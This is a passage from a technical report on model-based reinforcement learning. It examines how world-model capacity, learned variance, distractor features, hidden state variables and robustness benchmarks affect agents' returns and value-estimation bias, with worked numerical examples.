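If the network cannot reduce its error at some input, it can still lower the loss by predicting a larger variance there. For a fixed error e, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is e². An error of 3 therefore leads to a predicted variance of 9, even if the environment is deterministic.

A curve-fitting experiment tested how well uncertainty estimates reflect prediction errors in networks of different sizes, using y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x) with inputs between −1 and 2. The largest network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, fitted the curve well. Its ensemble disagreement was a good guide to error because it was high outside the training range, where predictions were unreliable. Networks with a single hidden layer of 2,048 or 64 units could not fit the whole curve. For these smaller networks, learned variance reliably reflected the errors inside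 the training range, but three kinds of ensemble and a dropout-based method did not.

High learned variance can result from either an inadequate model or a random environment, since both leave errors that the mean prediction cannot remove. On a task with real randomness, an agent that avoided every high-variance prediction might reject a correct model.

### Using a poor model selectively

Knowing where the model is wrong helps only if the agent uses that knowledge. *Selective MVE* gives less weight to targets from uncertain rollouts. The weight on the h-step target is proportional to exp(−c(h)/τ), where c(h) is the sum of the learned variances over the first h steps and τ controls how sensitive the weights are to that sum. Abbas and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and rollouts of up to four steps.

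| Learned variance at each step | Weight on the one-step target | Weight on the four-step target | Average rollout length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 0 | 1.0 |

With models of 4 and 16 units, selective MVE learned faster than DQN and reached the same final performance. It also helped with 64 and 128 units, possibly because even a large model makes unreliable predictions early in training. The agent appropriately relied on longer rollouts when the model was larger.

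Two further tests help explain the improvement. Ordinary MVE still failed when its model was trained with the new loss but its planning ignored the variance, so the loss alone did not produce the improvement. Replacing the learned variance with disagreement among five 4-unit networks worked about as well early in training, but the agent's performance consistently collapsed later. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the networks had converged on similar wrong predictions.

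Measurements of the model's true error support that explanation. In an ensemble of 20 networks with 4 units each, disagreement became less correlated with the error as training went on, while the learned variance became more correlated. A combination of the two had the highest correlation throughout. The planning study used only one task, with deterministic dynamics, so it does not show how well the method works when noise also raises the variance.

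### Smaller networks on Hopper

Voelcker and colleagues tested MBPO on Hopper with smaller models. They compared maximum likelihood with VaGraM, their loss function that weights errors by how much they affect value, and ran each condition 16 times.

| Model network | Weights between hidden layers | Maximum likelihood | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 200 units | 120,000 | Solved the task | Solved the task |
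| Three layers of 64 units | 8,192 | Lost performance | Almost unaffected |
| Two layers of 64 units | 4,096 | Could not stabilise the robot even briefly | Almost unaffected |

The model sizes are unevenly spaced: the first reduction removes about 93% of the weights between hidden layers and changes both width and depth, while the second removes only one layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show at what size performance starts to fall, or whether width or depth matters more. The coding bug that Voelcker and colleagues later corrected affected their comparison on other tasks, not this experiment.

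VaGraM's success shows that small networks could still support good behaviour on Hopper. As with the windy cart-pole, much of the damage depended on how training selected a model from those the network could represent.

VaGraM differs from MBPO's usual training by weighting the errors and by using deterministic networks instead of ones that predict a Gaussian distribution. To separate the effects of these changes, Voelcker and colleagues trained small deterministic networks on ordinary squared error, kept every other setting the same and ran the test eight times. Returns were significantly higher than with the small Gaussian networks, although learning became unstable in longer runs. VaGraM still did consistently better than the deterministic networks trained on squared error.

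Part of the performance drop that seemed to come from low capacity therefore came from combining a small network with a probabilistic training objective. Voelcker and colleagues suspect a problem with training Gaussian models by ordinary gradient descent. One possible mechanism is that the loss given above divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so an error at a point with variance 4 affects the mean a quarter as much as the same error at a point with variance 1. A small network can raise its variance on difficult transitions and then improve little on them. The ablation does not test this explanation.

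MBPO samples next states from the predicted distribution, so a large learned variance adds noise to the simulated transitions. Given the same variance, selective MVE would rely less on the model.

Neither Hopper experiment measured the return gap or the critic's bias. A robot that cannot stand may have exploited the model, or the model may have been too noisy for it to learn anything. Running the failed policy in the small model would help tell these explanations apart. If the robot also falls there, the policy has not learned a behavior that works only in the model.

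### What else changes with the size of a network

Making a network smaller also changes the optimisation problem. In the curve-fitting experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 standard units could represent 2,048 connected straight segments, which would follow the curve to within about 0.0001 if spread evenly over the training range. Yet after 300 passes through the data, training had not found a good fit.

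An experimenter can check whether a small model's errors come from poor optimisation or too little capacity by training it for longer on a fixed dataset, with several learning rates and starting points. If the training error keeps falling, optimisation is at least part of the problem. If the error stays high in every run and does not improve with more data, too little capacity is a more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

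Learning rates also need attention. Abbas and colleagues tried four for each model size, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Voelcker and colleagues kept the settings that Janner and colleagues had chosen for full-size networks. This simplified the comparison between losses, but some of the fall in performance with maximum likelihood may have occurred because the settings suited the small networks badly. Retuning everything would also be a problem, because if the small-model agent gets a new rollout length or more policy updates, the experiment no longer isolates the effect of the model.

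The experimenter should also leave the critic and policy networks at full size. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), agents learned robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. With a critic 1,024 units wide, a narrower policy network performed about as well as a full-size one. Reducing the critic's width to 400 or 200 units substantially reduced performance, even with a full-size policy.

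Shrinking the policy can also cause problems. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) shrank only the policy network of DrQ, a model-free agent that learns from images. Performance fell, the critic overfitted more and its value estimates became too low. Shrinking all the networks in an MBPO agent together could therefore bias its value estimates even if the quality of the model stayed the same.

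A true-dynamics control helps here too. It has no model network, so one set of runs can serve as the reference for every model size, as long as the critic and policy stay the same.

### Do larger world models reduce exploitation?

The most controlled recent comparison of model sizes is *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026). Kim trained separate world models for each of 26 Atari games, ranging from 2 to 96 layers, or roughly 6 million to 300 million parameters. All the models for a given game learned from the same 100,000 recorded transitions.

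Larger models did not always predict better on held-out data:

| Effect of adding layers | Number of games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions improved | 12 | *Assault* |
| Predictions soon stopped improving | 6 | *Freeway* |
| Predictions got worse past a certain size | 6 | *Amidar* |
| Predictions got worse, then recovered at the largest size | 2 | *Pong* |

Kim attributes the decline on *Amidar* partly to the task being too complex for even the largest model, given the limited data. But models with four or more layers fitted the training data almost perfectly. In this report's terms, they had too little data, and the larger models overfitted. Much of this experiment therefore tests models that are too large for their data, rather than too small for the environment. When Kim trained one model on all 26 games, increasing its size no longer worsened predictions on any game once the model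 was large enough to fit the training data.

Kim then trained agents inside the single-game models and scored them in the real games. The agents used the same learning algorithm throughout, and separate networks, fixed for each game, predicted the rewards and the ends of episodes. On four games, Kim compared two model sizes over 16 trials:

- On *Amidar* and *Qbert*, the 12-layer model led to better scores than a larger one.
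- On *DemonAttack*, 48 layers led to better scores than 24.
- On *KungFuMaster*, 4 and 8 layers did about equally well.

In these games, the model size with better held-out predictions also produced an agent at least about as good as the other size's agent. This is evidence that choosing the right size can raise return. We can learn little about exploitation from this result, because Kim does not compare each policy's return in the model with its return in the game.

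The fixed reward predictor reduces one kind of exploitation but does not prevent it. Kim selected the predictor to give few false rewards, because an agent could learn to pursue them. But its inputs came from the world model, so an unrealistic predicted state could still trigger a false reward.

*μ₀* (2026) reports a simpler trend for a world model that predicts three-dimensional motion. With the dataset fixed, growing the model from 342 million to 2.59 billion parameters reduced its prediction error over 32 steps from 0.240 to 0.223. The experiment did not measure how much a policy could gain from the remaining errors.

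*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) argues that false predictions often come from gaps in the training data, and that larger networks are not the only remedy. It used targeted data collection to adapt a 350-million-parameter model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. This supports improving data coverage, but a result at one model size doesn't show how a larger model would have performed.

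Greater capacity could increase exploitation. Spieler and Behnke say that policies generally tend to exploit inaccuracies in high-capacity models, though they did not vary model size in their own check. A flexible model can make large optimistic errors where it has little data, while a simpler one may not be able to represent them. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no reason to expect extra capacity to remove every reversal unless the model becomes equivalent to the environment.

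None of these size comparisons reports the return gap, so they cannot show whether larger models reduced exploitation or only raised return. The gap can widen even as return rises. Suppose a policy trained in a small model has a return of 100 in the environment and 150 in the model, while one trained in a larger model has returns of 200 and 280. The larger model has doubled the return in the environment, but the gap has grown from 50 to 80. To find out whether exploitation has also increased, an experimenter would have to run a common set of reference policies in both models and in the environment.

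## What happens when state features are added or removed?

An experimenter can make a network too small for its environment by shrinking the network, or by keeping its size fixed and adding features to the state. Adding *distractor features*, which affect neither the reward nor the features that matter for control, does not change the best achievable return, because an ideal agent would ignore them. Removing a feature can deprive the model, the policy or both of information they need, which may lower the best achievable return.

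### Extra dimensions on Hopper

Voelcker and colleagues ran MBPO on Hopper and appended a vector s of distractors to the robot's observation. At every step the vector changed by a fixed rule:

next s = s + sin(As), if the result has a magnitude below 20

next s = s₀, otherwise

A is a matrix of random numbers, and s₀ is a starting vector with components close to zero. Both stay fixed throughout training. The rule does not involve the robot's state or action, and s does not affect the reward.

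This rule is hard for neural networks to learn because the return to s₀ is a sudden jump and the sine can magnify small errors. For example, with one dimension and A = 10, an error of 0.01 grows about elevenfold in one step, because s = 0 stays at 0 while s = 0.01 moves to 0.01 + sin(0.1), or about 0.11.

Voelcker and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with VaGraM, their value-weighted loss, as they added distractor features to Hopper's observation, using the same seeds for both. The ordinary observation has 11 features, so the distractors soon outnumbered them. Without distractors, both methods reached a return of about 3,200.

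| Added dimensions | Share of all features | Maximum likelihood | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | Close to the original return | Close to the original return |
| 15 | 58% | Performance deteriorated | Significantly higher return than maximum likelihood |
| 20 | 65% | Could not stabilise the robot consistently | Could not stabilise the robot consistently |

Voelcker and colleagues attribute the failure at 20 dimensions to the critic having too little data to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. This would matter because VaGraM weights the error in each feature by the square of how steeply the critic's value changes with it. If the value changes three times as steeply with each of the robot's 11 features as with each distractor, the 20 distractors receive 20/(20 + 9 × 11), or 17%, of the total weight. If the critic treats all features alike, they receive 65%, the same as under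 ordinary squared error. The experiment did not test this explanation, for example by giving the critic more data.

In the test with small networks, replacing MBPO's Gaussian networks with deterministic ones trained on squared error recovered part of the lost return. With a challenging number of distractors, however, the deterministic networks achieved no significant return, so a remedy that works for a small network may fail when the state is too large.

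The policy and critic also received the distractors, so the model may not be the only part of the agent that failed. Two more runs would help separate the causes, one using model-free SAC on the same extended observation and the other using the true dynamics of both the robot and the distractors. If both also fail at 20 dimensions, better model training is unlikely to be enough.

### Noise, video and lookalikes

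Distractor features differ in how much a model can reduce its prediction error by learning them. If a feature is fresh random noise at every step, the best prediction under squared error is its average, which takes almost no capacity to represent. Once the model predicts that average, further training cannot reduce the error.

Noise can still take up space in a model that has to reconstruct its observations. DreamerV3, for example, compresses each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from it. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the NoisyShape environment. The agent's actions determine an object's colour, form and size, while its position is random at every step and the background comes from random videos. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read these properties from the latent state.

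DreamerV3's latent state recorded the object's random position almost exactly, although that position could not help the model predict anything. The model also lost much of the information about the object's form over 15 simulated steps. StarWM, which limits reconstruction to the parts of the image that its attention network selects, discarded most of the information about position. When the object followed a predictable path, StarWM kept track of its position for 15 steps. This second test matters because a model that always ignored position would have passed the first.

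Each frame of ordinary video resembles the last, so video is a more predictable distractor than noise, though not a fully predictable one. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on six control tasks with video frames either in order or at random. The standard version of StarWM did best with random frames. With frames in order, the version that also learned to predict rewards matched or exceeded the methods without reconstruction. This may be because the standard version looks for predictable content, and ordered video contains a lot of it.

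Distractors can also resemble the object that matters. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving lookalikes of the target to three environments, in nine levels of difficulty, without changing the task or the target's movement. It pairs each noisy image with a clean image of the same scene, so an experimenter can compare a model's predictions on the same events with and without the distractors. *CF-JEPA* (2026) measures success rates in a robot-arm reaching task with 16 distractors. At the most lenient threshold, where the arm must come within 6 centimetres of the goal, three world models succeeded in 55%, 79% and 83% of trials, averaged over three seeds. The last two are too close to rank, because their results varied by 5 to 6 percentage points between seeds.

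### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of distraction to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents learn from images. It changes the colours of objects, moves the camera and plays videos in the background, but keeps the physics of each task the same. In the easy setting, the camera can move up to 9 degrees in each direction and the backgrounds come from four videos. In the medium setting, the limits are 18 degrees and eight videos. The distractions either stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly during it.

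The agents in these tests had no dynamics model. The table shows the average scores of two agents that train on randomly cropped images, after 500,000 steps with moving distractions.

| Agent | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 343 | 103 |

In the medium setting, the agents barely outperformed a blind baseline, an agent whose camera pointed away from the task. Distractors can therefore ruin learning even when there is no model to exploit. A model-based agent's low score on this suite may be partly due to its perception or critic.

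Testing the three distractions separately would also have greatly underestimated their combined effect. In the easy setting, QT-Opt kept 80% of its score with a moving camera alone, 97% with changing colours and 87% with video. If the effects were independent, it would have kept 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87, or 68%, with all three together, but it kept 42%.

All these agents trained with the distractions. In another experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents on the clean tasks and added distractions only at test time. The best agents lost half their score when an unfamiliar video contributed less than 10% of the background's appearance. That experiment tests how well agents tolerate a changed environment, much like a dynamics shift, and provides little evidence about how they cope with distractors they have trained on.

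### Predictable but useless backgrounds

An agent's movements can have side effects, such as moving shadows, that are complex and easy to predict but useless for the task. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) introduces Reafferent DeepMind Control, an environment with this kind of distractor. The time elapsed in the episode (625 possible values) and the agent's previous action (sorted into four groups) determine which of 2,500 backgrounds appears, each a 16 × 16 grid of randomly coloured cells.

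A model can predict this background perfectly, but only by memorising it, because the colours follow no pattern. The 2,500 grids contain 1.92 million values, with three numbers per colour.

Training leads the model to memorise predictable backgrounds because each one it learns reduces the reconstruction error. The agent's images have 64 × 64, or 4,096, pixels. If the robot covers 5% of them, reducing the squared error of each background pixel by 0.01 lowers the total error by about 39. To lower the total by the same amount using the robot's pixels, the model would have to reduce the error of each by 0.19, or 19 times as much. The model can't reduce its error by memorising random noise, and Hutson and colleagues found that unlearnable distractions were indeed less challenging.

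The comparison used Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs, with three random seeds per agent. DrQ-v2 has no model. TIA, Denoised MDP and DreamerPro are model-based agents designed to resist distraction. The video test used only greyscale driving videos, without the colour and camera changes of the full Distracting Control Suite.

| Agent | No distractors | Video background | Predictable background |
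|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 |

Hutson and colleagues propose a method called PSP. Their paper gives PSP's video score as 409 in one place and 364 in another. Since 364 is also the score listed for DrQ-v2, the two entries may have been swapped.

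The other four model-based agents scored lower with the predictable background than with video, while DrQ-v2 scored higher. This suggests that much of the drop came through the world model, because DrQ-v2 should have scored lower too if the coloured grids were just harder to see past. DreamerV3's reconstructed images support this explanation, since they reproduced the background accurately but not the robot.

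Some of the specialised methods failed because they assume distractors take a particular form. Denoised MDP, for example, keeps information that is both relevant to the reward and under the agent's control. The coloured grids partly depend on the agent's actions, which makes them harder to separate from the robot.

PSP weights each pixel's reconstruction error by how strongly the policy's action depends on that pixel, then averages the weights over whole objects. It also trains the image encoder to leave out information about the agent's previous action. Adding only this second component to DreamerV3 raised the score from 158 to 324, and the full method scored 383. The background in this test depends partly on the previous action, so PSP may do less well against predictable distractors that do not depend on that action.

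Hutson and colleagues also tried weighting pixels by their effect on the critic's value, which extends VaGraM's idea to images. Used alone, this weighting scored 446 with the predictable background, more than the full method. Without distractors, it scored only 382, compared with 521 for DreamerV3, and testing only with distractors would not have revealed this lower score.

Results were much less reliable on Hopper Stand, a harder task. None of the 12 runs of the existing model-based agents learned it with the predictable background. One of PSP's three runs did, scoring 378, so PSP's average of 129 isn't close to the score of any single run.

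### Models that do not reconstruct the image

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBES, a method that drops image reconstruction. Its latent state has to predict only the next reward and the next latent state. VIBES is based on *bisimulation*, which treats two situations as equivalent if each action leads to the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each group of equivalent situations. Two images that differ only in an irrelevant background are therefore equivalent.

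A second network, the adversary, receives the full history and also predicts the next latent state. If it predicts better than the model, the latent state has left out something useful, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. A latent state that recorded everything would satisfy both requirements, so the pressure to discard distractors comes from a bottleneck. The latent state has only 50 dimensions, and fixed random noise limits how much information it can carry.

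Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the easy setting of the Distracting Control Suite with all three distractions moving. They trained it for 500,000 steps with five seeds and tested it with unfamiliar videos. The table includes HRSSM and CoRe, earlier methods designed to cope with distractors.

| Agent | Average over six tasks | Reacher-easy |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
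| HRSSM | 599 | 598 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |

The version with reconstruction keeps the rest of the architecture, so it is a better comparison than DreamerV3. Removing reconstruction raised the average from 417 to 606, and adding the adversary raised it to 701. The benefit varied by task, and on Walker-walk the version with reconstruction scored higher than VIBES (639 versus 574), although the difference was not statistically significant.

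VIBES's lead over HRSSM also depends heavily on one task. Its average was significantly higher, but it did significantly better only on Reacher-easy, which accounts for more than half of the difference in the averages. In Reacher-easy, an arm has to reach a goal that moves to a random location in each episode. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods concentrate on what the agent can control and so neglect the goal, which the agent's actions do not affect. If so, those methods remove a necessary feature while trying to filter out irrelevant ones.

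In Realistic ManiSkill, a second benchmark, extra capacity can compensate for distractors. A robot arm works in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. The table shows average returns over six seeds.

| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DreamerV3 | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| Larger DreamerV3 | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

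The larger DreamerV3 and VIBES did not differ significantly on either task, though DreamerV3 had about twice as many interactions with the environment. DreamerV3 devoted much of its latent state to the background scenes. On Lift Cube, 41% of the images it represented most similarly shared a background, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. A model can therefore represent a lot of irrelevant detail and still support good control if it has enough capacity to also represent what the task requires. The benchmark has no runs with plain backgrounds, so it is unclear how much of the small model's difficulty came from the scenes rather than the tasks.

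These comparisons rank agents by return. To find out whether distractors also make critics too optimistic, an experimenter would have to measure value-estimation bias at each number of distractors.

### Hiding the pendulum's velocity

A state is *sufficient* if the earlier history does not improve predictions of the next state and reward once the current state and action are known. The pendulum's angle and velocity together are sufficient, but the angle alone is not.

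Suppose the rod is 0.10 radians from upright and moves at 1 radian per second, in either direction with equal probability. Each step of Gymnasium's *Pendulum* lasts 0.05 seconds, so if we ignore gravity and torque, the next angle is either 0.15 or 0.05. A model trained on squared error without the velocity as an input will predict the average, 0.10.

If the value of an angle θ is −θ², the predicted state has a value of −0.0100. The two possible states have an average value of −(0.0225 + 0.0025)/2 = −0.0125, so the model overestimates the value by 0.0025. If this error recurred at every step, with γ = 0.99, the critic's overestimate would grow to 0.99 × 0.0025/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.25.

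The sign of the error depends on the curvature of the value function. For a smooth function V, the overestimate is approximately

V(average state) − average V ≈ −½V″σ²

V″ is the second derivative of the value function, and σ² is the variance that the hidden feature adds to the next state. In the pendulum example, V″ is −2 and σ² is 0.05², which gives 0.0025. A value function that curves downwards, like −θ², leads to overestimation, one that curves upwards leads to underestimation, and a linear one leads to neither.

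Value functions often curve upward in tasks that reward only reaching a goal. Suppose the value of being d steps from the goal is 0.95ᵈ, and the agent is equally likely to be 5 or 15 steps away. The average value is about 0.619, but a model that predicts the average distance of 10 steps gives 0.599, which is too low. Hiding a feature can therefore make an agent too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which way its value function curves.

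### Why the right probabilities may not be enough

A stochastic model could predict 0.15 and 0.05 with equal probability, which corrects the average value after one step. But if the model has no memory, it samples a new direction at every step, while the real rod keeps moving the same way. After two steps, the real rod is at either 0.20 or 0.00, but half of the model's rollouts have returned to 0.10.

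The table extends the example with the same simplifications. It gives the average value of −θ² after different numbers of steps.

| Steps ahead | Environment | Stochastic model without memory | Model that predicts the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | −0.0100 |
| 2 | −0.0200 | −0.0150 | −0.0100 |
| 10 | −0.2600 | −0.0350 | −0.0100 |

The stochastic model's one-step predictions are as good as they can be without the velocity, but after ten steps the model overestimates the value by 0.225. An experimenter who checked only one-step predictions would miss this error.

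Value-aware training is another partial remedy. Voelcker and colleagues showed in *λ-AC* that it can lead a deterministic model to predict a single state with the right average value. In this example, that state is an angle of √0.0125, or about 0.112, because −0.112² is about −0.0125. The rod never reaches this angle, and the prediction is right only for this value function. If the value were −|θ|, the correct average would be −0.100, and the same prediction would underestimate it by 0.012.

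Memory solves the problem more directly. If the previous angle was 0.05 and the current one is 0.10, the rod is moving away from upright at 1 radian per second, so the next angle is 0.15. Freed and colleagues write that the history replaces the state when the agent cannot observe everything. VIBES and DreamerV3 both keep information from earlier steps, whereas MBPO's model receives only the current state and action. Hiding velocity is therefore a much harsher test for MBPO, and anyone comparing the agents has to report how many past readings each one receives.

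Other hidden features are harder to recover. In Reacher-easy, the arm's earlier positions do not show where the goal is, though earlier rewards may give clues. Memory also cannot reveal a random gust before it happens.

### When removal has no effect

Image-based control in effect removes velocity from the state, because one still image shows a robot's position but not how fast it is moving. Stone and colleagues note that recent methods solve the DeepMind Control Suite as well from images as from the full state. On those tasks, the missing velocities evidently need not lower performance if the agent can compare several images. This evidence is indirect, since switching to images changes much more than whether velocity is available.

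Removing a feature may also have no effect because the agent never used it. In a test with a robot arm and a cube, *CF-JEPA* reports that success did not change even when the whole scene was covered or the camera was moved until the robot was out of view. The controller needed an image of the goal but did not use images of the current scene. The test therefore could not measure robustness, although another world model's 73% success rate with 128 distractors in the same environment might have been mistaken for exceptional robustness.

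Removing all relevant state features is a useful first check. If the agent performs equally well without them, adding distractors or hiding individual features will not be informative. If performance collapses, the experimenter still has to find out which part of the agent relied on them.

### Hiding a feature from the model, the policy or both

Three versions of the removal test answer different questions.

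Hiding the feature from the model alone is the cleanest of the three tests of model misspecification. The model no longer receives the pendulum's velocity but still predicts it, because the policy needs it during simulated rollouts. In the example, a model trained on squared error predicts an angle of 0.10 and a velocity of 0. The policy then trains on a rod at rest, although the real rod is always moving. In the environment, the policy and the critic still receive the true velocity, so the best achievable return does not change.

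**Hiding the feature from the policy** leaves the model with the full state. The experimenter removes the velocity from each state before passing that state to the policy. The critic can still use the velocity, because the critic is needed only for training. The model predicts the transitions in its data as well as before, but the policy may lack the information it needs to choose the right action, so a fall in return is not evidence of model exploitation.

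**Hiding the feature from both the model and the policy** is the most realistic version of the test, because it resembles a robot with a missing sensor. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a lower return can come from the model's errors, the policy's lack of information, or both. The effects of distractions compounded in the Distracting Control Suite, so estimating the combined effect from the separate ones may be unreliable here too.

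When a policy loses information, its score needs to be compared with the best score possible without that information. Suppose a controller has to push against a rod's direction of motion and loses 1 point whenever it pushes the wrong way. If it observes the velocity, it can score 0. If it doesn't observe the velocity, has no memory, and both directions are equally likely, no policy can average better than −0.5. An agent whose average falls from 0 to −0.5 is therefore still doing as well as possible.

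The following example shows how the reference changes the interpretation.

| Feature hidden from | Agent's return | Best achievable return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 210 | 10 |
| Model | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| Policy | 160 | 170 | 10 |
| Both | 110 | 170 | 60 |

The agent in the last row falls 100 points short of the original best return of 210. No policy could earn 40 of those points without the feature. In this example, the model's errors account for the other 60, the same loss as when only the model lacks the feature.

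The best achievable return is rarely known, but an experimenter can estimate it with a true-dynamics control that hides the same features from the policy and gives it the same memory. This estimate may be too low, because the control may not learn the best policy. Training a model-free agent for a long time on the same inputs provides a second estimate, and the higher of the two is the better reference.

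The experiment also needs a lower baseline. A blind agent, like the one Stone and colleagues tested, shows how much return an agent can earn without relevant observations. If the blind agent earns 100 in the example above, the agent in the last row has gained only 10 points from its remaining observations.

Hidden features also change how to interpret value-estimation bias. Suppose two situations look identical to the critic, are equally common, and lead to returns of 250 and 150. The best estimate for both is 200, which gives an average bias of zero but individual errors of −50 and +50. These errors come from the missing information, so better training would not remove them. Even this ideal critic will appear biased if the sample contains more of one situation than the other, so the experimenter should sample the situations in the same proportions as the policy encounters them.

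## What do existing robustness suites cover?

Robustness suites are public collections of tasks with built-in disturbances, mostly changes to the environment. An experimenter trains a policy, changes the environment, for example by making a robot heavier, and measures how far the return falls. This tests how well an agent copes with a dynamics shift, whether or not the agent has a model. Shrinking an agent's model or hiding a feature from it changes the agent instead.

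### The robust objective

Let P be the set of dynamics that an agent might face, called the *uncertainty set*, and let J_p(π) be the expected return of policy π under dynamics p. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return under a single p. *Robust reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over p in P of J_p(π) ]

The main alternative is *domain randomisation*, which draws new dynamics at random during training and maximises the average return. The two approaches can produce different policies. Suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait or a careful one, and three kinds of floor are equally likely.

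| Floor | Return of the fast gait | Return of the careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 20 | 60 |
| Normal | 100 | 65 |
| Rough | 120 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 65 |
| Worst case | 20 | 60 |

Domain randomisation favours the fast gait, while the robust objective favours the careful one, which scores 35 points lower on a normal floor but 40 points higher on a slippery one. The robust choice depends heavily on the uncertainty set. Without the slippery floor, the fast gait has a better average and a better worst case.

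It also matters whether the dynamics can change during an episode. Many robust algorithms train against an imaginary adversary that picks new dynamics at every step. If the adversary can choose independently for every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*, then in theory fixed and changing dynamics give the same worst case. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS* that most real situations lack this property. A robot's torso, for example, cannot be heavy during one step and light during the next. An agent trained against such an adversary may prepare for impossible robots and therefore earn less return on realistic ones.

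### One term for two tests

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, applied the robust objective to MPO, a model-free algorithm, so their agents do not learn a dynamics model. They use "model misspecification" for cases where an agent trains in one environment and performs poorly in a perturbed version of it. The "model" is the training simulator, which stands in for the deployment environment.

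The robust agent acts in a single, unperturbed simulator. For each recorded state and action, three simulators with different physical settings each compute a next state, and the critic's target uses the lowest of the three states' estimated values. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the estimates are 50, 46 and 38, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 38, or about 38.6. A "soft-robust" version uses the average instead, which gives about 45.2.

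Mankowitz and colleagues tested ordinary, robust and soft-robust agents on nine simulated tasks, each with three physical settings not used in training. The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one on all nine tasks, and the soft-robust agent did so on eight. When they gave the ordinary agent three times as many training episodes on two of the tasks, it still performed worse.

The robust agent also beat domain randomisation on the same two tasks, though the choice of test settings may have helped. On one of them, a pendulum task, the training lengths were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and the test lengths were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Every test length was longer than every training length, which probably favours an agent that prepares for the extreme case. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the third training length closer to the test lengths, performance improved.

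A fall in return under a dynamics shift resembles the return gap, because both compare one policy's returns under two sets of dynamics. In a shift test, the experimenter chooses how the dynamics differ, but optimising against a learned model can steer an agent towards the model's errors.

A shift test can also bypass the learned model. MBPO uses its model only for training, so if an experimenter freezes a trained agent and then makes the robot heavier, the policy network chooses every action without the model. PETS plans with its model at every step, so the same change makes the predictions it plans with wrong. The two agents could lose the same amount of return for different reasons.

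An inadequate model can make an agent look robust. Suppose an agent with a good model earns 900 in the original environment and 700 in the changed one, while an agent whose model is too small earns 150 and 145. The first loses 22% of its return and the second only 3%, because the second agent's return was already low. A robustness score based on the percentage lost would rank the second agent higher, though the first is better for almost any practical purpose.

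### The Real-World RL suite

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2020) introduced a suite that adds practical difficulties to eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Experimenters can delay actions, observations or rewards, add noise, make sensors fail, add state features and change physical properties such as the length of a pole. The suite can also impose safety constraints, and it supplies fixed datasets for agents that learn offline.

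The main tests used four of the tasks and two model-free agents, D4PG and DMPO. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed the physical properties after D4PG had finished training, its policy failed completely in many cases. When they drew new values for the properties in every training episode, wider ranges slowed learning. The suite can also change a property gradually, which gives an agent time to adapt, and then reset it, as happens when a part wears out and is replaced.

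The suite's hardest benchmark combines most of the disturbances. Its easy level delays actions and observations by 3 steps and rewards by 10, adds mild noise, gives sensors a 1% chance of failing for a step, adds ten irrelevant features and slightly changes the robot. The agents came close to their best performance when they faced these easy disturbances one at a time. The table shows D4PG's average scores, out of 1,000, when it faced them together.

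| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walker walk | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Quadruped walk | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walk | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO's score also fell sharply, and on the humanoid it dropped from 788 to about 1 at the easy level. These scores show that mild disturbances can greatly reduce performance when combined. Identifying which combinations are responsible would require adding or removing the disturbances one at a time within the combined test.

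The humanoid's "easy" level may also be harder than its name suggests. In the published settings, the default joint damping is 0.1, but the easy level samples values between 0.6 and 0.8, at least six times the default. For the other three robots, the easy range includes the default value.

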